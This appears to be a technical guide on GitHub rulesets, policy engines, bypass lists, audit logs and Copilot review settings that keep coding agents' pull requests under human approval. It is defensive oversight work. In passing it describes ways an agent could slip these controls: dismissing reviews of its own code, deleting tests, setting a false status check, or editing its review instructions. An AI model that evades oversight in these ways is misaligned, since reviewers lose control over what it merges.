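A reviewer who requests changes blocks the merge until they approve. Reviewers go on holiday or leave the company, so GitHub lets others dismiss the blocking review. According to Main Branch, anyone with write access could do this under a ruleset until July 2026. A developer could therefore dismiss a security engineer's review and merge if other people had given the required approvals.

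GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* announced a setting that lets only chosen users, teams and apps dismiss reviews. The shop could list the head of security and a deputy, so that someone can act when a reviewer is away. It should leave coding agents' apps off the list, because an agent trying to finish its task should not be able to dismiss an objection to its own code. The announcement covers rulesets at the repository level, so an organisation that manages its rules centrally may have to configure this in each repository.

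### Scans and paths that no approval can unlock

Even after reviewers approve a pull request, a ruleset that requires code scanning results blocks the merge if the security scan is still running, if it finds a problem at or above a chosen severity, or if nobody has configured the required tool. A pull request that passes the scan still needs all the required approvals.

GitHub is also previewing a rule based on code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. It can block a pull request if coverage is below a minimum or has dropped by more than a set number of percentage points. This would catch an agent that deleted many tests, but probably not one that deleted a single sign-in test in a large project.

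All these rules act at the merge, which is too late for some files because the agent's commits are already on GitHub. If an agent pushes a file of live passwords to its own branch, everyone with access to the repository can read it even if the pull request never merges. A push ruleset rejects the commit when the agent tries to send it to GitHub. It covers every branch and all the repository's forks, which are copies under other accounts. Administrators can block up to 200 paths, as well as file types and oversized files. Push rulesets are available for private and internal repositories on the Team plan, but not for public ones.

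Pulumi's *RepositoryRuleset* (2026), the manual for a tool that manages such settings as code, gives an example that blocks workflow files and files ending in ".env", where developers often keep passwords. Blocking the ".env" files makes sense for the shop. Blocking workflows would stop its developers from editing CI files unless an administrator exempted them, and exempted people wouldn't need anyone's approval under that rule. The required reviewer rule suits workflows better because it allows an edit once the right people approve it. Since a single asterisk doesn't match a slash, the shop should also use patterns that include subfolders, such as "\*\*/.env" and "\*\*/\*.env".

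### A complete ruleset

The configuration below is in the format GitHub's API accepts. It requires one general approval for every change to the main branch, two approvals from the security team for changes to sign-in files, and one from the dependency team for changes to manifests and lockfiles.

```json
{
  "name": "main-approvals",
  "target": "branch",
  "enforcement": "active",
  "bypass_actors": [],
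  "conditions": {
    "ref_name": {
      "include": ["refs/heads/main"],
      "exclude": []
    }
  },
  "rules": [
    { "type": "deletion" },
    { "type": "non_fast_forward" },
    {
      "type": "pull_request",
      "parameters": {
        "required_approving_review_count": 1,
        "dismiss_stale_reviews_on_push": true,
        "require_last_push_approval": true,
        "require_code_owner_review": false,
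        "required_review_thread_resolution": true,
        "required_reviewers": [
          {
            "reviewer": { "id": 101, "type": "Team" },
            "minimum_approvals": 2,
            "file_patterns": [
              "src/auth/**/*",
              "!src/auth/locales/**/*.json"
            ]
          },
          {
            "reviewer": { "id": 102, "type": "Team" },
            "minimum_approvals": 1,
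            "file_patterns": [
              "**/package.json",
              "**/package-lock.json"
            ]
          }
        ]
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "code_scanning",
      "parameters": {
        "code_scanning_tools": [
          {
            "tool": "CodeQL",
            "alerts_threshold": "errors",
            "security_alerts_threshold": "high_or_higher"
          }
        ]
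      }
    }
  ]
}
```

Team 101 is the security team and team 102 is the dependency team. An administrator would replace these invented numbers with the teams' real identifiers. The empty "bypass_actors" list means nobody is exempt. The "deletion" rule stops people from deleting the main branch, and "non_fast_forward" stops them from overwriting its history.

The security team's list exempts only JSON files in the translations folder, because exempting the whole folder would also exempt any program code an agent put there. Code owner review is off because the required reviewer entries already enforce the required approvals, though the shop can keep a CODEOWNERS file to request other reviews.

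Push rules go in a separate ruleset whose target is "push". The administrator also needs to add the limit on who may dismiss reviews to the pull request rule, through either the settings page or the API.

### Can one approval satisfy several rules?

Suppose a security engineer approves a change to the sign-in file. Her approval counts as one of the two required from the security team. The number of people who must approve the change depends on whether GitHub also counts hers as the one general approval that every change needs.

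A code owner's approval appears to count toward the minimum number of reviews, though GitHub's documentation doesn't cover this directly. In GitHub's example of overlapping rules, one rule requires three reviews and another requires two, but the total required is three, so the same reviews count toward both. The forum reply to mantzas also treats the owner's approval as part of the minimum, since it describes combining a minimum number of reviews with CODEOWNERS so that at least one of the approvals comes from the owning team.

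The clearest description of the required reviewer rule comes from Mergify, a company whose software merges pull requests automatically once they meet set conditions. Mergify's *Honor GitHub ruleset required reviewers* (2026) announced that the software now waits for the approvals this rule requires. According to Mergify's manual, the software checks that each named team has the requested number of approvals, ignoring entries whose patterns match no changed file. Nothing in the description limits an approval to one team, so an approval from a person who belongs to two teams would count for both. This is Mergify's reproduction of the rule, not GitHub's own account, but Mergify has good reason to get it right, since its product would otherwise wait for approvals that GitHub doesn't need.

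An administrator can test whether one approval counts toward several requirements. In a spare repository, the administrator sets up a ruleset that requires one general approval and one from each of two teams for the same file. Someone opens a pull request that changes the file, and a tester who belongs to both teams approves it once. If GitHub then allows the merge, that approval has satisfied all three requirements.

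### Three pull requests

The table shows how the shop's ruleset applies to three agent pull requests, assuming that scans pass, GitHub treats the initiator as the author, and one approval can count toward several requirements.

| Pull request | Approvals required | Sum of the requirements | Fewest approvers | Fewest people, with the initiator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New button colour on the product page | One general | 1 | 1 | 2 |
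| Thirty-day session with the existing library | One general, two security | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Thirty-day session with a new package | One general, two security, one dependency | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Any colleague with write access can approve the button colour change. Two security engineers are enough for the session change with the existing library, because either one's approval also counts as the general approval. If a web developer approves first, that meets the general requirement, but the pull request still needs both security engineers, so three colleagues read it.

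The version with a new package needs approval from two security engineers and a dependency reviewer. If one of the engineers also belongs to the dependency team, two approvers can meet all the requirements, and three people take part instead of four. If the test shows that GitHub doesn't let approvals overlap, the "sum of the requirements" column gives the number of approvals needed.

The shop wanted both a colleague and a dependency reviewer to approve each new package. Under this ruleset, one approval from a dependency reviewer satisfies both the general and the dependency requirement, so a pull request that only adds a package could merge without the other colleague's approval. Raising the general number to two would fix this, but it would add a reviewer to every change, even one to a button's colour. A better solution is a third required reviewer entry that demands one approval from the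 shop's developers for changes to manifests and lockfiles. The developers' team and the dependency team must then have no members in common, or one person's approval could again satisfy both requirements.

A team that must supply two approvals also needs at least three members, and preferably four to allow for holidays. If the security team has only two members and one of them asks an agent to change the sign-in code, only one eligible approver remains, so the pull request can never get two security approvals.

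If an app is the pull request's author, even a second general approval doesn't fully protect the sign-in files. An initiator on the security team can give one of the team's two approvals herself, so the session change could merge with only two people involved instead of three. This can't happen if agents open pull requests in the initiator's name.

Before relying on the ruleset, the shop should open harmless versions of these pull requests and check that the approvals GitHub requires match the table. It should also test moving a file out of the sign-in folder, because it is unclear from GitHub's description of the rule whether a moved file still matches under its old location. If the test shows that sign-in code can leave the folder without the security team's approval, a required status check that looks at both the old and new locations would prevent this.

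## Can stricter rules apply to agents alone?

The ruleset for the online shop's main branch applies equally to pull requests from developers and agents. Suppose the shop wants one human approval for code written by a developer, two for an agent's pull request, and three if the agent's pull request changes authentication files. A GitHub ruleset can't do this alone, because none of its conditions refer to the author. The shop would have to add a program that checks the author, keep agents' work somewhere with its own rules, or require the higher number of approvals for everyone.

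### What a ruleset can test

As of August 2026, GitHub's list of available rules had no condition based on who wrote a change. A branch ruleset selects branches by name, and its required reviewer rule determines which teams must review a change by the files it affects. An organisation can also choose which repositories a ruleset covers. On the Team and Enterprise plans, it can filter them by visibility, language or properties it defines itself, according to GitHub's *Filter-based ruleset targeting* (2025). But if a developer and an agent change the same file on the same branch, a ruleset cannot treat them differently.

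A ruleset can treat accounts differently through its bypass list, but the list can only exempt them from rules. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) explains that GitHub disables Copilot's agent in a repository whose rules it can't follow, and that an administrator can unblock it with an exemption. The shop couldn't apply a strict ruleset to agents alone by exempting every developer, because the exemption depends on who merges the pull request. A developer who merged an agent's work would skip the strict rule too.

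GitHub treats its own agent differently in some ways, but administrators can't extend this treatment to approvals. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), when Copilot pushes changes, the repository's automated workflows wait until a person allows them to run, because they may have access to tokens and secrets. Administrators can now turn off that wait, but the setting doesn't change how many people must approve the merge.

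### A policy engine that counts approvals

A policy engine can apply rules based on pull request attributes that a ruleset doesn't consider. Danjou, in *More GitHub workflow automation*, recalls that early users of Mergify, the merging software he helped build, wanted rules based on many criteria, but GitHub allowed rules only per branch. His team built an engine that could match any attribute of a pull request and show the result as a check. If the shop's ruleset requires that check, a pull request can merge only if it passes.

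The shop's policy needs only a few lines of logic, which the engine runs whenever someone opens, updates or reviews a pull request:

```
policy   = read the policy file from the target branch
latest   = newest commit on the pull request

by_agent = the pull request's author, or the author of any
           commit in it, is not in policy.human_team
auth     = any changed file, under its old or new name,
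           matches policy.auth_files

approvers = members of policy.human_team who approved latest,
            except the pull request's author and anyone
            who wrote a commit in it

needed = 1
if by_agent:           needed = 2
if by_agent and auth:  needed = 3

if count(approvers) >= needed:  report "success" on latest
else:                           report "pending" on latest
```

The policy lists the members of the human team and treats every other account as an agent, so a new agent gets the stricter rule without anyone updating a list. The stricter rule also covers Dependabot, and the shop would need a separate exception to keep requiring only one approval for its patch updates. The policy counts only people's approvals, because GitHub lets an organisation count approvals from Copilot's code review toward the number the ruleset requires.

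For the thirty-day session, the engine detects an agent's commit and a changed sign-in file, so it requires three approvals. The ruleset still requires two from the security team. Approvals from two security engineers and one other colleague satisfy both. The file-based requirement is worth keeping in the ruleset because sign-in changes will still need the security team's approval if someone misconfigures the engine.

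The engine may count approvals differently from GitHub. GitHub doesn't count an approval from the person who started Copilot's task, but the logic above excludes only the pull request's author and its commit authors, and Copilot is both. If GitHub lets that person record an approval, the engine would count it, and the two approvals could come from her and one colleague. To require two other people, the engine would have to find her name in the commits' co-author line and exclude her too.

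The shop may not have to write its own software for this. *policy-bot*, an open-source engine from the software company Palantir, reads a file of rules. Each rule lists the conditions under which it applies and the number of approvals it requires from named teams. The conditions can cover the author, commit authors, changed files, labels and the number of changed lines. The engine ignores a rule if the pull request doesn't meet its conditions.

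This lets the shop require one approval for a developer's pull request and two for an agent's. The shop writes one rule that requires one approval and applies only when the author belongs to the developers' team, and a second that requires two approvals and always applies. It then joins them with "or". An agent's pull request can pass only under the second rule. A further condition on commit authors would cover agent commits inside a developer's pull request.

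By default, *policy-bot* keeps approvals after new commits and counts a thumbs-up comment as an approval. The shop should make approvals lapse when someone pushes new commits, and accept only formal reviews. An administrator can then simulate a pull request, for instance with one more approval from a named person, without affecting the real result.

Other engines offer similar conditions. *Reference the pull request author in conditions with {{ author }}* (2026) announces that Mergify's conditions can compare commit authors with the pull request's author, which would help find agent commits that a developer submitted. Anthropic's Claude Approvals instead has a model read a policy in plain language, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). Fixed code is the better choice for this rule because counting approvals requires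 no judgement.

### Why the ruleset should name the engine's app

According to GitHub, any person or program with write access to a repository can set the state of any status check in it. Coding agents usually have write access because they need it to push their branches. If the ruleset accepts the check from any source, a "success" that didn't come from the engine could allow the merge.

The setting that prevents this is the check's expected source. Once an administrator selects the engine's app there, GitHub blocks the merge if anyone else has set the status. In the API's format, the shop would add this rule to its ruleset, with the app's real identifier in place of the invented number:

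```json
{
  "type": "required_status_checks",
  "parameters": {
    "strict_required_status_checks_policy": false,
    "required_status_checks": [
      { "context": "approval-policy", "integration_id": 5001 }
    ]
  }
}
```

GitHub accepts an app as the source only if it has permission to write statuses and has recently reported a check, so the shop should first run the engine on a test pull request.

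The engine also needs its own app. If it ran as a workflow in GitHub Actions, the expected source would be GitHub Actions, which reports results for every workflow in the repository, including any that an agent has just edited. A separate app can also have narrow permissions. For example, *policy-bot* needs only read access to the code, though it must be able to write statuses and request reviewers.

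The policy file also needs protection. *policy-bot* reads it from the target branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules for its own merge, and the file can point to a policy in another repository that agents can't edit. If there is no policy, *policy-bot* posts no status, and the missing required check blocks the merge. The same happens when *policy-bot* is down, which is the main drawback of running it. A team that can't keep a small server available would do better with rules that GitHub enforces itself.

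### A separate branch or repository for agents

Instead of using an engine, the shop could have agents open pull requests against a separate branch, "agent-work", where a ruleset requires two approvals. Somebody would later merge that branch into main. GitHub can enforce the higher number of approvals there because the ruleset applies based only on the branch's name.

However, the main branch's ruleset doesn't stop an agent from opening a pull request directly against main, where one approval is enough. Blocking those pull requests requires a program that checks the author, which the shop wanted to avoid. The second merge needs its own review, since approval on one branch doesn't carry over to another. If agent-work has collected a week of changes, the reviewer gets a diff too large to read properly.

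Separate repositories are more practical where the work divides that way. An organisation could define a property called "agents-allowed", set it on the repositories where its agents have write access, and use GitHub's filter to require two approvals in all of them. Access rights, which GitHub does enforce by account, keep the agents out of other repositories. Developers who work in the agents' repositories also need two approvals, so this approach suits a company with many small repositories better than one with a single large repository.

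### Recognising agent code

GitLab (2025) listed "Who authored this code?" among the simple questions that agents had made hard to answer. An engine can apply a stricter rule to agent work only if it can identify that work, and how easy it is to identify depends on how the agent connects to the platform.

Agents with their own app accounts are the easiest to identify. GitHub marks these accounts as bots, and *policy-bot* can match them by name. The "actor_is_agent" field in GitHub's audit log also marks agents' actions. A ruleset can't read the log, but the shop could compare it with a month of merged pull requests to find any agent-written ones that the engine treated as human work. This check would miss agents that GitHub doesn't identify.

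A signed commit proves cryptographically that the holder of a particular key made it. If an agent signs with its own key, its commits are reliably identifiable, and *policy-bot* can test for signatures by named users or keys. But a developer's signature doesn't prove that she made the commit herself, since an agent on her laptop may sign with her key. Some agents may not sign at all. GitHub said in November 2025 that Copilot's agent couldn't, so a team should check a recent Copilot commit before writing a rule that depends on its signature.

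The author's name on an unsigned commit is weak evidence of who wrote it. GitHub matches the email address in the commit to an account, so a mistaken or false address credits the commit to the wrong person. If GitHub doesn't recognise the address, *policy-bot* in effect ignores the commit. Requiring signed commits largely fixes these problems. For GitHub Enterprise, *policy-bot*'s manual instead recommends a check at the time of the push.

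When a person asks an agent for work on GitLab, that person is the author of the merge request, so an engine that checks only the merge request's author would miss the agent. According to GitLab, when the agent pushes a commit directly, Git records the agent's service account as the commit's author and the human as its committer, the person who applied the change, so the engine has to read the commit's author. Scheduled automations are easier to spot because the service account is both author and committer.

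Charlie Labs' *Repo safety* warns that an agent working through a developer's own account may leave no mark, because GitHub can't tell the two apart. GitLab's combined identity doesn't cover this case either, since GitLab excludes its chat agent on the website and in the editor.

That leaves voluntary signs, such as a label on the pull request or a line in the commit message. Some contributors never mention their use of AI, so a missing label shows very little. The engine can still require more approvals when a label is present, as long as removing the label never lowers the number below what the author and files require.

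### The same controls on other platforms

GitLab's controls resemble GitHub's. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval policies*, a policy on its Ultimate plan can respond to security findings, to licences or to any merge request, and none of these conditions depends on who the author is. A policy can single out merge requests with unsigned commits, which would roughly identify agents if all the developers signed their work and the agents didn't. But GitLab can itself sign commits that arrive through its API, so some agent commits might not be caught. As on GitHub, a policy can exempt named accounts, including service accounts.

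Gerrit, an open-source review system that the Android project uses, can apply rules based on who made a change. An administrator writes submit requirements, each with one expression that defines which changes it covers and another that defines the conditions those changes must meet. For example, a requirement can require two top votes for any change that an agent's account uploaded.

The table adds Microsoft's Azure DevOps development platform and the OWNERS files of Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many servers. It gives only the general design for these two and Gerrit, so administrators should check the details in the manual for their version.

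| Platform | File conditions | Author conditions | Self-approval | Central enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Required reviewer rule or CODEOWNERS | None; the bypass list can only exempt accounts | Authors can't approve their own pull requests | Organisation rulesets |
| GitLab | CODEOWNERS, separate from approval policies | None; can test for unsigned commits and exempt accounts | Off by default; a policy can also exclude commit authors | Policies for a group of projects |
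| Azure DevOps | Adds required reviewers by file path | None in branch policies | An administrator decides; can also exclude the last person to push | Policies across a project's repositories |
| Gerrit | Submit requirements can test file paths | Submit requirements can test the uploader or author | A requirement can ignore the uploader's own vote | Projects inherit requirements from a parent |
| Kubernetes OWNERS | An OWNERS file in each folder names its approvers | None in OWNERS files | A listed approver can approve her own change, but someone else must also review it | Shared settings for the merging bot; OWNERS files stay in each repository |

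GitLab's policy settings can bar a merge request's author and commit authors from approving it, but only if the merge request violates the policy. If a policy responds only to security findings, a merge request with no findings stays under the project's ordinary settings. To exclude commit authors everywhere, an administrator should use the rule that covers any merge request.

An external engine can also add author conditions on GitLab and Azure DevOps, because both can wait for an outside program's result. Azure DevOps lets an administrator name the account that may report that result, for the same reason that GitHub has an expected source.

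### One rule for everyone, or a stricter one for agents

GitHub and Charlie Labs both favour the same rule for every pull request, whoever opened it. GitLab similarly considers prompting an AI system to write code equivalent, for compliance purposes, to writing it yourself. This suggests that a pull request written by an agent should get the same review as one written by the person who prompted it.

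One GitLab customer, which requires one approval from someone other than the author, wants a stricter rule for agents alone. As it prepares to let agents open merge requests on their own, it wants to require two human approvals whenever an AI service account wrote a commit, and one for everything else. The feature request made on its behalf, *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits*, says GitLab has no built-in way to do this. The request takes the view that agent code needs extra validation, but offers no evidence that a second approval finds more faults in it.

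There are sound reasons for that view. An initiator may not have read the diff and, if an app is the author, could give the only approval herself. GitHub warns only against giving agents less review, so its advice doesn't rule out extra review for them.

An agent-only rule encourages developers to hide their use of agents. A developer in a hurry can avoid the second approval by running the agent in her editor and submitting the code as her own. Her colleagues then review it without knowing that an agent wrote it, and the organisation loses both the extra reviewer and the record of the agent's involvement.

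Exempting people from the second approval also saves less as agents do more of the work. If every pull request needed two approvals, 100 pull requests would need 200. If only agents' pull requests needed two, the total would be 117 at the 17% share that agents had on GitHub in March 2026, and 140 at September's share of about 40%. In a team where agents open 80 of every 100 pull requests, the total would be 180, only a tenth fewer than if everyone's needed two.

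The best choice for the shop is to apply the file rules to everyone and use the engine only to add a reviewer when an agent is visibly the author. If a developer submits an agent's sign-in change under her own name, the engine will require one approval instead of three. The ruleset will still require approval from two security engineers, because it applies to the file regardless of who wrote the change.

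## Who may bypass or change the rules?

The online shop's ruleset requires two security engineers to approve any change to the sign-in files, but an administrator can delete that requirement, suspend it or exempt a colleague from it. If thirty people have administrator access to the repository, any one of them can do this alone. The protection a merge rule provides therefore depends on how well the shop controls who can edit, suspend or bypass it.

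### Who controls a ruleset

A repository's administrators can manage its own rulesets, as can anyone with a custom role that includes editing the rules. Organisation owners, and people to whom they give a specific permission, can manage organisation rulesets, which can cover many repositories, according to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization*. A large company may have an enterprise account that groups several organisations. GitHub's *Enforcing code governance in your enterprise with rulesets* explains that only enterprise owners can create rulesets at that level.

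The shop should keep its approval rules in an organisation-level ruleset, which repository administrators can't loosen. Developers often get administrator access to a repository for reasons unrelated to review, such as connecting a deployment tool.

Some other permissions give control over the rules. An organisation ruleset can select repositories by a property such as "production", so anyone who can edit that property can exempt a repository from the ruleset. Only the owners, or a few people they choose, should have that right. An access token with write permission for repository administration can create rulesets through GitHub's API. A coding agent doesn't need that permission to push a branch or open a pull request, so its token shouldn't have it. SLSA likewise defines an administrator as a human.

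One authorised person can change a ruleset without anyone else's approval. To involve a second person, the shop can keep the ruleset's settings in a repository that requires two-party review and have a deployment tool apply them. A daily comparison with the live settings would reveal any manual edits. The comparison has to check the bypass list separately, because GitHub omits that list from exported rulesets.

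### Bypass actors and their modes

A bypass actor is a user, team, role or app that a ruleset exempts from its rules. A repository ruleset can exempt administrators and owners, everyone with the maintain or write role, teams, apps and Dependabot. An enterprise ruleset can also exempt deploy keys, which let a machine push to a repository, and Copilot's agent. Exempting the write role would exempt almost every developer.

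GitHub's *Rulesets Best Practices* (2024) recommends exempting roles, such as all repository administrators, in rulesets that cover a whole organisation or enterprise. For approval rules, exempting a small named team is safer, because the number of administrators tends to grow.

Each entry on the list has one of three modes:

| Mode | What happens when the actor breaks a rule | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
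| Always allow | GitHub checks the rules and asks whether the actor wants to bypass them; the actor can also push directly to the branch | Rarely needed for approval rules |
| For pull requests only | The actor must open a pull request, then can choose to bypass the rules and merge it | Emergency merges |
| Exempt | GitHub doesn't check the rules and shows no prompt | Moving repositories in bulk |

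"Always allow" is the default, so an administrator has to select the narrower pull request mode. That mode leaves a record in both the pull request and the audit log.

GitHub added the exempt mode in September 2025 for trusted automation that makes many changes. According to GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025), an ordinary bypass requires a deliberate act and shows prominently in the audit records, while an exemption skips enforcement silently. No person or coding agent should be exempt from an approval rule, because the organization could lose its main way of noticing that a merge lacked approvals.

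### Exempting Copilot from a signing rule

Since November 2025, GitHub has let teams exempt Copilot from chosen rulesets. GitHub gave signed commits as an example of a rule the agent can't follow. With an exemption, a team can use Copilot and still require its developers to sign their commits.

The exemption is reasonable for signing, but a bypass entry covers every rule in its ruleset. If the shop added Copilot to the list for its existing ruleset, the agent would also be exempt from the approval requirements, against GitHub's own advice. The shop can keep the signing exemption away from its review rules by dividing them into separate rulesets according to who may skip them:

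| Ruleset | Rules | Bypass list |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Pull request with one general approval, which lapses after new commits; no deleting or overwriting the branch | Nobody |
| Specialists | Approvals from the security and dependency teams | Emergency team, for pull requests only |
| Checks | Code scanning and the policy engine's status check | Emergency team, for pull requests only |
| Signing | Signed commits | Copilot |

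GitHub combines all four rulesets, so an actor who can bypass one must still satisfy the others. If agents open pull requests through their own apps, the first ruleset needs to require two general approvals.

The signing exemption should let Copilot push unsigned commits to its own branch, but it belongs to Copilot's account and might not apply when a developer merges those commits into main. The shop can test this with a harmless pull request. If the merge fails, the shop should change the signing ruleset, not the approval rules.

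### Running workflows before anyone has looked

A person normally has to click "Approve and run workflows" before a repository's workflows run on Copilot's changes, but since March 2026 repository administrators have been able to turn this step off. GitHub explained that waiting for a person delays the test results and makes it slower to check Copilot's work.

When the approval step is off, code that nobody has read can run inside a workflow. GitHub warns that this code may gain write access to the repository or access to the secrets stored for its workflows. Because the setting covers the whole repository, an administrator should keep the approval step on if even one workflow holds a deployment key or can write to the code. If the workflows only run tests, with read-only access and no secrets, faster results are probably worth the remaining risk.

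Where the step stays on, whoever clicks the button should first read the diff, especially any change to the workflow files. Their click doesn't count as approving the pull request.

Repository administrators can also turn off the security checks that Copilot runs on its own code. If they do, the shop's code scanning rule still applies, as long as they can't edit the organisation's ruleset.

### Emergency merges

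Suppose that a fault in the new session code locks customers out at two in the morning. An on-call developer has an agent write a fix, but no security engineer is awake to approve it. GitHub lists other situations in which a pull request can't satisfy the rules, such as an external check that never finishes or a team with only one member. Its suggested procedure is for an authorised role to use the bypass and for the ruleset's owners to review bypasses every week. The shop still has to decide who holds that role and what they must do:

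1. The developer opens a pull request, and a second on-call person reads and approves it. The "Two people" ruleset requires this at any hour.
2. A member of the emergency team records the incident number, the missing approvals or checks, and the reason that customers can't wait for them.
3. That member bypasses the specialist ruleset and merges. Only humans belong to the team.
4. Someone from each team whose approval was missing reviews the change by the end of the next working day, or within four hours of the start of that day if it affects sign-in code. Any correction follows the normal rules.
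5. The head of security removes the on-call staff from the emergency team when the incident ends, and after 24 hours at the latest.

These deadlines are a judgement. A weekly review can reveal patterns, but it's too slow for unreviewed sign-in code that customers are already using.

The fifth step needs a reminder or a scheduled job because team membership doesn't expire by itself. Anyone who can add people to the emergency team can give them the bypass, so only the head of security and a deputy should be able to add members.

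GitHub's delegated bypass lets a contributor request an exception, which a chosen group approves or denies within seven days. It covers push rules, such as a ban on certain files, so the shop can't use it to replace a missing approval on a merge.

A bypass affects only one merge. Disabling the ruleset would also let the fix merge, but every other pull request could then merge without the required approvals until somebody enabled the ruleset again.

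### What a lapse does to a compliance claim

Under SLSA, a control counts only while the organisation enforces it continuously. The organisation has to record the revision at which enforcement began, document what the control does and provide evidence that it has stayed on. The resulting claim does not cover earlier revisions.

Suppose the shop has enforced two-party review since 5 January. On 10 September an administrator disables the ruleset for an hour, and one pull request merges. According to SLSA, a revision that enters the branch while a control is off breaks that control's continuity, and the organisation must re-establish it from a new revision. The shop can then claim continuous two-party review only from the first revision after it restores the ruleset, not from 5 January. If nothing had merged during that hour, SLSA's wording suggests that continuity would survive, but the shop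 would need logs to prove it.

SLSA doesn't mention emergency merges. It allows lasting exceptions for trusted robots and lets organisations remove content for legal or privacy reasons, but neither exception covers an urgent fix. Its two-party rule requires agreement before the change enters the branch, so a second review the next morning comes too late. On a strict reading, one person merging alone in an emergency breaks the claim just as a disabled ruleset does.

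The shop's procedure avoids this because two people still agree before the merge. But it interrupts the specialist reviews, so if the shop also tells its customers that a security engineer approves every sign-in change, the shop has to restart that claim. If a very small company has only one person on call, it can let that person merge alone and accept the break in its claim, which is better than leaving customers locked out.

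GitHub keeps a ruleset's history for 180 days and lets administrators restore an earlier version. An auditor who asks for a year of evidence will need records that the organization has stored elsewhere.

### Introducing the rules in stages

Introducing strict rules all at once can block so much work that administrators start granting exemptions. GitHub recommends starting in test repositories, with the ruleset in the non-blocking Evaluate mode. The organisation then extends the trial to a few pilot teams, and then to all the repositories it wants to cover, before making the rules active. The trial should last at least one sprint, the fixed period for which a team plans its work, often two weeks.

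During the trial, the Rule Insights page shows which actions would have passed or failed. The shop should review the failures before it enforces the rules. If half of them come from a status check that often times out, the shop needs to repair that check. If many pull requests lack security approvals, it can compare their number with the security team's available hours. Developers should also know about the rules, and how to request an exception, before the rules block their work.

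A team whose plan lacks Evaluate can activate the rules in one low-risk repository first, then add more repositories as it fixes the problems it finds.

A GitHub ruleset left in Evaluate mode still appears in the settings but isn't enforced. GitHub's API for listing a branch's rules returns only active ones, so a daily script can use it to confirm that the approval rules are on. For SLSA, continuity starts with the first revision that the active rule protected, so time in Evaluate mode doesn't count.

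### Which events to monitor

GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes four fields that help explain an agent's action. When Copilot opens the pull request for the thirty-day session, "action" is "pull_request.create" and "actor_is_agent" is true. "agent_session_id" identifies the session, and "user" is the developer who started it.

| What to look for | Where it appears | What the shop should do |
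|---|---|---|
| A change to a ruleset or its bypass list | Events beginning "repository_ruleset" | Alert a second administrator immediately |
| An agent's change to workflows, instructions or tool connections | "git.push" and "pull_request" events in which "actor_is_agent" is true | Check that the right team approved it |
| A change to secrets that agents can use | Events beginning "environment" | Confirm it with the person responsible for those secrets |
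| A merge that bypassed a rule | Rule Insights | Match it to a recorded emergency |

GitHub recommends watching for ruleset events in which the actor is an agent. The shop should investigate every ruleset event, because people change rulesets too, and an agent that uses a developer's account may appear in the log as the developer. The audit log also doesn't identify the files in a push, so the second row needs a program that combines the log with the notifications GitHub sends about each push.

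The enterprise audit log shows agents' activity for the last 180 days, and administrators can open agent sessions from the last 28 days. Enterprises can send audit events to a separate monitoring system to keep them longer. Since July 2026, some enterprises can also send the prompts, responses and tool calls from agents' sessions as part of a preview, according to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). Those records would help a security engineer reviewing an emergency fix the next morning find out why the agent changed a particular line.

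GitHub also has a dashboard that shows which repositories have the most bypasses. If the shop finds twelve bypasses in a month and nine happened because the policy engine was down, it should make the engine more reliable. If the other three have no recorded reason, the head of security should ask for one that week, while the people who merged the changes still remember it.

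## Can an AI reviewer supply one of the approvals?

The online shop's ruleset requires one general approval for every change to the main branch. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot code review, supply that approval. If the shop allowed this without limits, an agent could change the colour of a button, Copilot could approve the change, and the developer who asked for it would be the only person involved.

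### Comments, assessments and approvals

By default, Copilot comments on specific lines and rates each comment high, medium or low in severity. According to GitHub, people can reply to these comments, resolve them or hide them, as they would a colleague's. The comments don't approve the pull request or formally request changes. But the shop's ruleset blocks a merge while any comment thread is unresolved, so a Copilot comment should block the merge until someone resolves it.

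Every Copilot review also includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment appears in the overview comment and doesn't affect the merge. Copilot's approval can count toward the required number only if administrators have allowed it.

People can easily mistake an AI approval that doesn't count for an approval that does. In July 2026, before Copilot's approvals could count, GitHub explained that the reviewer list grouped them with approvals that did. Developers should therefore check the merge requirements instead of the list.

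### What administrators can control

Copilot's approvals are in public preview, so GitHub may still change how they work. They are off by default, and GitHub gives administrators different choices at each level:

| Level | Choices |
|---|---|
| Enterprise | Keep approvals off everywhere, or let each organisation decide |
| Organisation | Turn them on everywhere, turn them on for chosen repositories, let repository administrators decide, or keep them off |
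| Repository | Turn them on or off, and choose which file paths Copilot may approve |

It is unclear how the path limit applies to a pull request that changes both a permitted file and another one. The announcement says administrators choose the paths Copilot may approve, while the user guide says paths control which of its approvals count. It would be safest if the approval didn't count, but the shop should test this.

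A new commit cancels Copilot's approval. Copilot doesn't review the new version unless somebody asks it to or an administrator has turned on "Review new pushes" in the ruleset.

GitHub also offers two levels of review depth, Lite and Balanced. Balanced uses a stronger model and is the default. Whoever requests the review can choose the level, and that choice overrides the administrator's default. A Balanced review costs an estimated $0.25 to $5, compared with $0.05 to $1 for a Lite one. At 200 pull requests a month, the shop would pay between $50 and $1,000 for one Balanced review of each, plus the computing time. The overview comment shows which level Copilot used.

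Teams can give Copilot instructions on what to look for in a review. In July 2026, GitHub said Copilot took these from the base branch. It now takes them from the branch under review. This lets developers test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets a pull request change the instructions for its own review. This is another reason to require a person's approval for changes to agents' instruction files. Copilot's reviewer also reads REVIEW.md, so the shop should add it to its list of protected files.

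### Can Copilot replace a code owner or a team member?

GitHub says Copilot's approval satisfies the "required-approval rule", but its descriptions of the preview mention neither code owners nor the required reviewer rule.

Copilot's approval probably satisfies neither of these, because both depend on named people or teams and Copilot doesn't belong to the shop's security team. An administrator can check this in a spare repository by having Copilot approve a change to a file that has both a code owner and a required team.

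If this is right, Copilot's approval wouldn't save the shop any work on sign-in files, because the two security engineers' approvals already cover the general requirement. But it would allow changes that need no specialist to merge without any colleague having read them.

Counting Copilot's approval would also undermine the two-approval rule for pull requests that an app opens. If the initiator gives one approval and Copilot the other, only one human has agreed to the change.

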